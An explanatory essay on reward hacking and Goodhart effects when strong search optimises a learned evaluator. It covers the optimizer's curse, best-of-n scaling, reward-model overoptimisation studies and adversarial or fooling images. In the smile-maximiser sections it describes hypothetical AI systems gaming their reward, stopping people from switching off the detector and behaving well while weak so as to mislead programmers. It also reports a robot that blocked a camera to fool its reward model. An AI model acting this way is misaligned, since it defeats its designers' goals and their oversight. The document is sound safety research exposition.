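# Strong search against a learned proxy: adversarial outputs and coherent pursuit of the proxy

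## Three ways in which optimising a learned score can fail

Proxy optimisation means improving a measurable stand-in for something that is hard to measure. It is common outside computing. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. The practice is nearly universal in machine learning, because nobody has a formula for "be helpful" or "make people happy" that a computer could maximise. Designers instead supply a score that a computer can calculate, and the system looks for whatever scores highest.

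The *true objective* is what the designers want. The system cannot measure it directly, so it optimises a measurable stand-in, the *proxy*. The proxy often comes from an *evaluator*, a learned function that scores an input. Examples include a classifier that outputs the probability that a photo shows a cat, a value function that estimates how well a position in a game will turn out, and a reward model that predicts how much people would like a chatbot's answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write *r*\* for the true objective and *r̃* for the proxy, and call the proxy misspecified whenever it does not rank the possible outputs in the same order as *r*\*.

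*Search* is any process that generates candidates and keeps those with higher scores. Examples include drawing a hundred answers and keeping the best, gradient ascent, planning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The process need not find the best possible candidate. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) likewise uses "optimising" for a process that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, wherever it stops. *Optimisation power* is how far search moves the output away from what the generator would have produced without selection. Researchers often measure it as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

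### Goodhart's law

The general worry about proxies has a name from economics. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation itself causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. They sort the cases into four types, which Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, had earlier illustrated with height and basketball:

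- **Regressional.** Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best 6′3″ professional.
- **Extremal.** At extreme values of the proxy the world may differ from the ordinary world in which proxy and goal went together. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
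- **Causal.** Proxy and goal correlate, but pushing on the proxy does not move the goal. Taking up basketball does not make anyone taller.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with goals of its own, knows the proxy and games it. Aspiring players lie about their height.

The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial type is too broad to be very useful, and doubts that the original law was about the regressional type. The extremal type matters most for learned evaluators, and it comes in two forms. In one, the proxy is too simple a model of the goal, like a straight line fitted to a curve that looked straight over the observed range. In the other, the proxy was right where people checked it, but the relationship changes at more extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

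Garrabrant's toy model shows why optimising a proxy can work at first and fail only when the search becomes stronger. Each possible outcome is a point with a proxy value *U* and a true value *V*. The points follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, in which *U* and *V* correlate, but only points within a distance *R* of the centre can exist. The search draws *n* points and keeps the one with the largest *U*. If both values have variance 1 and their correlation is *ρ*, a point with proxy value *U* has an expected true value of about *ρU*, so while *n* is modest, more search improves both. But every feasible point must also satisfy *U*² + *V*² ≤ *R*², so as *n* grows, the selected point approaches (*R*, 0), where the true value is only average.

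If *ρ* = 0.8 and *R* = 5, for example, the expected true value is 2.4 at *U* = 3 but below 1 at *U* = 4.9. This drop would not show up in ordinary data, which almost never includes points that far out.

*Overoptimisation* is the stage at which more search raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward abruptly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing. They also cite Pan and colleagues, who optimised deliberately flawed proxies and found this kind of failure in five of nine settings. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that under strong optimisation the developers' utility can fall without bound, and that this is plausibly the default.

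The toy model falls far short of that conclusion, because the true value in it only returns to the average, as expected for an outcome picked at random. Whether the outcomes with the highest proxy scores are worthless or disastrous depends on what outcomes exist at that extreme, and Goodhart's law does not determine that.

### A system that maximises smiles

A 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard illustrates the difference. He suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* uses this proposal as the model for a whole class of mistakes. In a simplified version, a smile detector takes in an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The designers want happy people, but they tell a system to make that number as high as possible.

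Yudkowsky's argument starts from the detector's training data. Suppose the positive examples are photos of smiles and the negative ones are photos of frowns, cats, boats and cars. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits all of these examples, but so does a rule that also accepts a microscopic smiley face built out of molecules. Which rule the detector learns therefore depends on how the learning algorithm generalises, and high accuracy on ordinary photos does not show which one it learned.

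Suppose first that the system may submit any image. A neural network's output has a gradient with respect to each pixel, and *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes how to use it to find which pixels to make slightly lighter or darker to change the score. A change too small for a person to notice can completely change the classification. A search that follows the gradient ends at a picture that scores near 1 but looks like static, or like the frowning photo it started from. Such a picture is an *adversarial output*, which scores high because the evaluator errs on it and does not achieve what the score is supposed to indicate.

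If the system displays its highest-scoring picture on a screen, people see static and don't smile. The designers get a useless result, but there is little other harm. The same can happen with plans. A sequence of motor commands might score highly because of a quirk in the evaluator, then make a robot twitch when executed. This could be dangerous if the robot is a crane, for example, but the damage would be that of a malfunction.

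Despite their name, adversarial outputs belong mostly with the extremal type of Goodhart's law. The adversarial type involves a second agent who games the proxy, whereas here the AI itself selects the input to maximise something, as John_Maxwell (2019) points out in *The Goodhart Game*. Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism for language models: early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality, but strong optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of output that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score.

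Optimisation can still fail when the system submits only plans that would work. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the standard example: an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into beaming smiles. The detector gives a high score to the predicted scene, a crowd of faces with raised mouth corners. The plan produces that scene as predicted, but it injures everyone whose face it paralyses. This is a *misjudged plan*, a realistic, workable plan whose bad outcome the evaluator wrongly scores as good.

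Trained smile classifiers make errors of this more realistic sort. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) looked for changes to a photo that would flip a classifier's prediction. On ordinary classifiers, plain gradient search only produces noise that people cannot see. So they passed each candidate image through a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures back into realistic ones, before the unmodified classifier scored it. This removed the invisible noise, so the search had to make visible changes to the face.

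They noticed in the results that the classifier seemed to treat high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of a smile, so they tested this on real photographs. The classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. This informal check does not show how often the error occurs, but it does show that a classifier can be open to both kinds of error at once, and that restricting the search to realistic images changes which kind it finds.

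### When the system keeps at it

A paralysed crowd could result from one bad choice. The system might score a thousand plans, pick that one, and choose something unrelated the next day. In *coherent pursuit of the proxy*, a system's actions work together across situations to make the proxy's actual score high. Such a system would secure materials and energy, build as many as possible of whatever its detector scores as smiles, and keep people from switching the detector off. Its evaluator repeatedly scores actual outcomes, and the system carries out its plans successfully each time. The harm extends to anyone who is in the way or whose body contains matter the system can use.

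Yudkowsky's best-known image for this is a galaxy tiled with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the story contradicts itself because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. The objection works against a system whose only intelligence is in its detector, since a system that fooled itself that easily would not get far.

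But the two abilities can belong to different parts of the system. A *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from a sequence of actions, may represent the difference between a face and a smiley even though the evaluator gives both the same score. The system could then distinguish the two but would have no reason to act on the difference. An important part of Hibbard's point still holds: coherent pursuit needs a good deal of competence somewhere outside the flawed score. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on such failures, similarly observes that failures ending in extinction presuppose an agent more capable than any before it, whereas in many other failures the AI does not do much.

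Hibbard's second reply was that future detectors would recognise human expressions better than people do and would reject molecular pictures of smiles. Yudkowsky grants this for the sake of argument, but says that even a detector that accepted every real human smile and nothing else would accept a smile that somebody had wired into place. A system seeking such smiles would also look well-behaved while it was weak, because it could produce them only by pleasing its programmers. One commenter on the essay doubted this explanation, arguing that a system that counted smiles would gain almost nothing from a few programmers' faces compared with what it could manufacture later. Once it understood this, its main motive for behaving well early on would be to mislead the programmers.

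Coherent pursuit of the proxy also differs from *reward-seeking*, which means choosing actions because they are expected to be scored well, whatever the task. If the graders started rewarding frowns instead of smiles, a reward-seeker would switch to frowns, but a smile-maximiser would keep pursuing whatever its detector counts as a smile.

### Plans, predictions and outcomes

How each failure comes about depends partly on what the evaluator scores. If it scores a proposed plan directly, as when a reward model grades a written strategy, an odd turn of phrase may be enough to produce a mistakenly high score, whatever the plan would do in the world. If it scores a predicted future, a world model first forecasts what the plan would lead to. The forecast may then be wrong, or the forecast may be right and the score wrong. Only the second error gives a misjudged plan. A plan chosen because of a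 false forecast will usually just not work.

If the evaluator scores the actual outcome, the system must change something in the world to raise its score, which rules out many ways of cheating but not all. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which was enough to trick the learned reward model. The smile-maximiser could do the same by holding a printed pattern in front of its own lens. That takes more skill than submitting a file of pixels, but far less than remaking the world.

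There is little doubt that a proxy can diverge from the true objective. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of behaviour raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. They proved that when a system may adopt any behaviour, including randomised behaviour, every pair is hackable unless one function gives all behaviours the same expected total or both rank them identically. In their example, a robot has three rooms to clean, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot scores better by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two clean.

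The theorem covers static on a screen, frozen faces and a galaxy of smileys alike, so it can't be used to predict which of these failures stronger search will produce. The classifier with the cheekbones suggests that this depends partly on the range of candidates open to the search, and Hibbard's objection suggests that it also depends on the competence of the rest of the system. Because image generators produce realistic faces and very little static, some people think the first kind of failure is no longer the one to expect, but others disagree.

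## How selecting by score selects the evaluator's errors

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will usually keep one that the evaluator overrates. Ordinary noise in the scores is enough to cause this, but by itself it only makes the winner less good than it looks. Stronger search makes the outcome worse only if the errors are unusually large or fall mainly on bad candidates.

### The optimizer's curse

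A candidate's score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is its true value and *X* is the evaluator's error. If the error on each candidate averages zero, the score of a candidate picked at random is correct on average. But the top candidate's score tends to be too high, because a candidate can come top by being good or by having a large positive error, and usually both contribute.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and the client takes the one with the highest estimate. In the simplest example it gives, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the client should expect to be disappointed by that much. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

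The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often. It is 0.54 if the true values are −1, 0 and 1, and 0.21 if they are −2, 0 and 2. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these figures, which replaced much lower ones caused by a simulation error.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's error cannot be negative on average. Let *w* be the candidate with the highest score and *b* the one with the highest true value. Then

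*U*(*w*) − *V*(*w*) ≥ *U*(*w*) − *V*(*b*) ≥ *U*(*b*) − *V*(*b*).

The first step holds because *V*(*b*) is at least *V*(*w*), and the second because *U*(*w*) is at least *U*(*b*). The last expression is the error on *b*, which averages zero. The winner's average error is therefore at least zero, and it is positive if errors sometimes make another candidate score higher than *b*.

Choosing the top scorer can still make sense. If the true value *V* and the error *X* are independent and normally distributed around zero, a candidate with score *U* = *V* + *X* has an expected true value of *U* × Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)). When the two variances are equal, half of any increase in the winner's score is, on average, an increase in true value, so more search still helps. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the value expected before the evaluation. Ben-Haim objects that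 someone has to supply the probability distributions for this. With a learned evaluator, this is hardest at extreme scores, where there is little data to estimate the distributions from.

### How far best-of-n moves the output

The simplest search of this kind is *best-of-n* sampling. A generator produces *n* outputs independently, the evaluator scores them, and the system returns the top one. Best-of-*n* is convenient for theory because calculating its optimisation power doesn't require looking at the outputs.

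Rank everything the generator might produce by score, and let *u* be an output's percentile, from 0 to 1. Without selection, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of *n* outputs falls below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winners. The average of log *u* is −1/*n*, which gives

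KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With natural logarithms, the distance is measured in nats. It is 5.9 nats for a thousand samples and 12.8 for a million, so taking a thousand times as many samples roughly doubles it.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is an upper bound. If a generator has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with *n*. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the *n* samples rarely include duplicates, as with long texts.

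### A toy example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how rare errors come to dominate. Suppose the evaluator scores ordinary plans correctly, and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One plan in a million triggers an error that adds 10 points to its score, though the plan is no better than average. The search is best-of-*n*.

| Plans sampled | Chance of meeting an error | Best ordinary score, on average | Average true value of the chosen plan |
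|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 4.9 | 1.8 |

The chance that *n* samples include at least one error is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. An error that appears is almost always selected, because its score is around 10 and an ordinary plan scores that high only about once in 10²³ draws. At a thousand samples the evaluator looks excellent, and a test on that many random plans would most likely find nothing wrong. The average true value of the selected plan peaks near *n* = 50,000, then falls to almost zero by ten million samples, while its average score keeps rising.

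Now add a misjudged plan, such as the one that paralyses people's faces into smiles. Suppose the plan takes ten particular steps, the generator produces each one independently with probability 0.1, and the evaluator also scores the complete plan at 10. The complete plan then turns up with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion draws. The search finds the error after about a million draws, ten thousand times sooner than it finds the plan. If it stops at the first score near 10, it ends with the error in 9,999 runs out of 10,000.

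The same comparison works in nats. Selecting only outputs that have a property of probability *p* requires log(1/*p*) nats, which is 13.8 for the error and 23.0 for the ten-step plan.

This result depends heavily on the generator. If each step had a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.1, the ten-step plan would be about as common as the error, and at 0.9 it would make up a third of the generator's outputs. The result also assumes blind sampling. If the evaluator gave partial credit for each correct step, a search could find the correct steps one at a time, in about ten tries each, and finish in about a hundred draws. The counting argument therefore applies when the generator rarely produces workable plans and the evaluator has errors that can be triggered without planning. It is not a reason to expect adversarial outputs from a generator that already plans well.

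### Measurements on language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true objective. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies, using either best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

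Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and let the gold score *R* start at zero. The curves that fitted best were

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constant *α* mostly determines how fast the true score rises at first, and *β* mostly determines how soon the evaluator's errors make it fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and falls more gradually.

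"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports a best-of-*n* formula that was chosen using data up to *n* = 1,000 and still held when the experiment was extended to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats. That is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Attempts to find an equally good formula for the proxy's own score failed.

Larger proxies gave a higher peak and a smaller *β*. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since below that the proxies did little better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many new comparisons made a substantial difference. An optimised model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy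 and gold. The experiments covered only these two model sizes, both small by today's standards.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to make the same progress, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation power between methods. A penalty on KL divergence acted like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and *α* to the regressional type of Goodhart's law, and *β* mostly to the extremal type. The normal-noise formula supports their explanation of *β*, because under its assumptions the true value could never fall, so something else had to be wrong with the proxies at high scores. The fitted formula also implies that the loss becomes infinite in the limit, but that extrapolates far beyond 10 nats. Since the gold score is a model's output,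 the experiment does not account for any error in the gold model.

### Heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether an evaluator's errors would make a KL penalty useless depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(*tx*) × P(*X* > *x*) goes to infinity as *x* grows, for every positive *t*. For example, a power law has heavy tails and a normal distribution has light ones.

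Suppose the evaluator's errors exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*³, for *x* above 1. Then one output in 10¹² has an error above 10,000. A system that draws one in a thousand of its outputs from these outputs, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 15. Its KL divergence from the original system is only about 0.02 nats, because its behaviour changes so rarely. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

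Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are heavy-tailed and true value is not, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the original model close to zero, yet are no better than that model. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty makes true value grow without limit. A similar contrast appears when a system has no KL penalty and accepts any output that scores above a threshold. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed error brings the expected true value back to that of an unselected output.

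The heavy-tailed result shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, two open reward models were used to score random token sequences and text from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case with random tokens.

They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences against one of the models. The best sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, too little to justify the added divergence. A stronger search might have found a better exploit, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

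Light tails and independence together rule out overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues found it even though the reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. In their counterexample, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator makes errors only on outputs whose true value is between −1 and 1. These errors have mean zero at every level of true value and a variance of 4. An extreme score therefore almost always belongs to a mediocre output with a large error, and stronger search does not raise the winner's true value above 1.

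### Wrong answers with more variable scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) develops a closely related idea for questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-*n* succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one. The average scores of the two groups matter most when the sample is small, but as it grows, the group whose scores vary more eventually produces the highest score.

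Suppose that right answers have scores with mean *μ*₁ and standard deviation *σ*₁, and wrong answers have *μ*₂ and *σ*₂, both normally distributed. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

*n*\* = exp[(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² / 2(*σ*₂ − *σ*₁)²].

The turning point is very sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, *n*\* is about 3,000 when the standard deviations differ by 0.25, but only about 7 when they differ by 0.5.

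To test this, Yano and colleagues used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or coding problem with a language model, and scored them with highly ranked reward models. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had larger variance, a combination that makes accuracy eventually fall with more sampling. They also tried stopping early, at an *n*\* estimated from the scores alone. This improved accuracy where the fall occurred and saved samples, but it did not improve accuracy where more sampling kept helping. According to the theory, best-of-*n* can keep improving even when scores are heavy-tailed, as long as the right answers have the heavier tail.

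Another way to find the stopping point is to calibrate it on a sample of true scores. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this with the HedgeTune algorithm. In one test they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about 50 samples onwards, a softened best-of-*n*, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer, got about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-*n*.

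They justify the method with a theorem that the true reward under best-of-*n* has at most one turning point. As worded, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, but some bounded rewards have more than one turning point. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The expected reward is then 0.40 for one sample, 0.61 for three, 0.05 for fifty and 0.99 for five thousand. A single peak is a reasonable guess for many reward models, but a fall in the true reward does not prove that more search would keep lowering it.

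Designers can also try to make the errors rarer. An *ensemble* combines the scores of several evaluators, for example by taking the lowest. If two evaluators in the toy example each had their own one-in-a-million error, and the errors were independent, only one plan in 10¹² would fool both. That would make the error rarer than the ten-step plan, assuming both evaluators misjudged that plan's outcome. But evaluators trained on similar data are likely to share some errors. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that ensembles reduced reward hacking in earlier experiments but did not eliminate it, and proposes pessimism about uncertain scores as a remedy that leaves the reward model unchanged.

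### Hackable and correlated proxies

So far the search has chosen among finished outputs, but a similar analysis applies to an agent that acts over many steps. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy is hackable if such an agent can randomise its behaviour.

A variant of their cleaning robot shows why randomising matters. The owner still values all three rooms equally, but the proxy now counts the attic and the bedroom instead of the attic alone. If the robot must commit to a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is safe, because no choice that raises it lowers the true reward. If the robot may randomise, the proxy is no longer safe. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 1 on the proxy and 2 in true reward. Switching to cleaning the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6, and otherwise nothing, raises the average proxy reward to 1.2 but lowers the average true reward to 1.2.

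Expected reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions as linear functions, some change in these frequencies raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and an agent that can randomise its behaviour can make that change. Restricting the agent to behaviours that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not prevent this, but restricting it to a finite list of behaviours can.

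A proxy is hackable if a harmful change exists, whether or not an optimiser makes it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised many proxies in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, and varied how far each proxy was from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell as optimisation became stronger. This rate depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it can't be used as an estimate for real reward models, but it shows that optimising a hackable proxy need not lower the true reward.

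They explain the falls geometrically. The behaviours available to an agent form a many-sided solid, and optimisation moves through it in the direction that improves the proxy fastest. When it hits a face, it has to continue along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The face acts like the boundary in Garrabrant's toy model, where search did harm only once it reached the edge of what was possible.

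A designer might instead rely on the proxy's correlation with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) measure that correlation, *r*, over the situations a trusted *reference policy* encounters and the actions it takes there. They say that reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. To prevent this, they penalise the agent for departing from the reference policy's pattern of behaviour. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. In their experiments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

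They also prove a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let *g* be the agent's gain on the proxy. The true gain is then at least

*rg* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²),

where χ² is a measure of distance between distributions that grows quickly when rare behaviour becomes common. It is instructive to put best-of-*n* into this bound. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain is still slightly positive at *n* = 50, but it has gone by *n* = 60. A correlation that looks excellent on ordinary outputs therefore guarantees very little about heavily selected ones. The true reward may well keep rising after that, but the correlation no longer ensures it. And where the reference policy never goes, the correlation puts no limit at all on how bad the true reward can be.

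### What the winning output looks like

Gao and colleagues include some of the winning answers from their experiment, including those to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The winner was "A sponge" with ten samples, a remark about tornadoes with a hundred, and a definition of a pothole with 30,000. The proxy's score rose each time. The gold score fell for the tornado remark but was higher for the pothole definition than for "A sponge", so the gold model was presumably also making an error. All of these answers are readable English because best-of-*n* can only return text the language model might have written anyway.

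The average curve doesn't show what kind of output the search selects. Each derivation represents an output only by its score and its true value, so a falling true value could mean meaningless text, a fluent wrong answer or a workable plan that injures people. The toy example distinguishes an error from a ten-step plan only because it assumes a probability for each. Finding out which comes first in a real system requires knowing what its evaluator's errors look like and how easily its search can reach them.

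## Why the exploits are local in shape

In the toy example, the ten-step plan was hard to find because completing only some of the steps didn't raise the score. With real evaluators, partial matches often do raise it. A classifier is trained only to separate the examples in its training data, and it can often do that by adding up small cues, regardless of how they fit together. An input can then score highly if it contains many of the right cues, even in an arrangement that makes no sense.

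An exploit of this kind is *local*, meaning that each part raises the score more or less independently of the others, so a search can find the parts one at a time. Workable plans are rarely local in this sense, because one missing step can make the rest worthless.

### How tiny changes add up

*Gradient ascent*, which can make a photo of a frowning face score as a smile, repeats three steps:

1. Run the image through the network to get its score.
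2. Work backwards through the network to calculate, for every pixel, how making it slightly lighter would change the score.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score.

The procedure gives each pixel its own adjustment and doesn't require the adjustments to form a mouth or any other object. It also works on any input made of numbers, such as a sequence of motor commands.

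*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear classifier to explain why such small changes can have such a large effect. The score of a linear classifier is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If no pixel may change by more than *ε*, the best attack adds *ε* to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts *ε* from every pixel with a negative one. With *n* pixel values and weights of average size *m*, this raises the score by *εmn*, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes very little.

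For example, a colour photo of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 and the weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing every value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in the direction that raises the score adds 5.9 to it. If the score is a log-odds that starts at −3, the classifier's probability for "smile" goes from 5% to 95%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.015 if all the weights are equally large. In a small greyscale image with 784 values and the same weights, the best attack with this step size adds only 0.03 because there are fewer values to change.

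Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried a single step of gradient ascent on several networks. They changed each pixel in images of handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits easy for people to read. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Researchers call such slightly altered inputs *adversarial examples*.

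Combining several networks helped little, because they evidently shared many of their errors. An ensemble of twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds misclassified 91.1% of the digits designed to fool all twelve and 87.9% of those designed to fool just one.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a serious objection to the linear explanation. It divides the space around an image into regions where the network is exactly linear. The path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, more than a path in a random direction does, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear near the image. But a function with many linear pieces can still rise along most of them, which is enough for small changes to add up.

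On another account, the exploited patterns are useful evidence of what an image shows, but people don't see them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial examples with the wrong labels, such as photos of birds altered so that a classifier would identify them as bicycles, and labelled "bicycle". The network then did well on ordinary photos, so the faint patterns must correlate with bicycles in ordinary data. They stop being good evidence when a search adds them to fool the classifier, which makes these exploits a clear case of Goodhart's law.

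### Pictures with the right parts

Adversarial examples start from real photos. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) studied what a search would produce from scratch. Their evolutionary search made random changes to a collection of images and kept any image that scored higher for some class than all earlier images. AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photos to recognize 1,000 categories, assigned the scores.

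When the search mutated pixels separately, the results looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence was only about 22%, although 45 classes reached 99%. Another version built images from smooth and repeating patterns and reached a median confidence of 88% in 5,000 rounds. People could not recognise these *fooling images*, but once they knew the label, they could often see a reason for it. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, the "starfish" had orange on blue, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons.

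Many of the images repeated one element many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. They concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects. A network that had learned the structure of a remote control should have given a lower score to one with too many buttons.

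Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the regular patterns came from the way the search built its images. Images without regular patterns can also fool a network. When the researchers gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of pure random noise, it assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit in 98% of them. The form of an exploit therefore depends on the search procedure as well as the evaluator.

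The DeepDream pictures show this too. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with random noise and adjusted it towards what a network classified as, say, a banana. This did not work well until they also required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in natural images. The results then contained recognisable objects, but with some mistakes. Dumbbells, for example, came with muscular arms attached, perhaps because the network's training images never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it.

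They also amplified whatever a layer of the network detected in an existing photo, then fed the result back in. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird turned into a detailed bird, and horizons filled with towers and pagodas. Some of the animals were mixtures of recognisable parts that did not belong together, such as a "pig-snail" and a "dog-fish".

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how accurately a network can classify images from small patches alone. Their network, BagNet, scores each patch separately and averages the scores, so it ignores the patches' positions. With patches 33 pixels wide, the right class was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet photos. With patches 17 pixels wide, it did about as well as AlexNet. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by the fingers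 of the person holding it.

Such a network gives five unconnected wheels a higher bicycle score than a photo of a real bicycle. Its highest-scoring image is roughly the patch that scores highest, repeated everywhere, much like the repetitive fooling images.

Brendel and Bethge built BagNet to have this limitation, so its success shows only that local cues are enough to do well on ImageNet. Other networks might still use the whole object. VGG-16, a popular network at the time, apparently made little use of it, since its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when photos were scrambled into textures. Deeper and more accurate networks combined information over longer distances.

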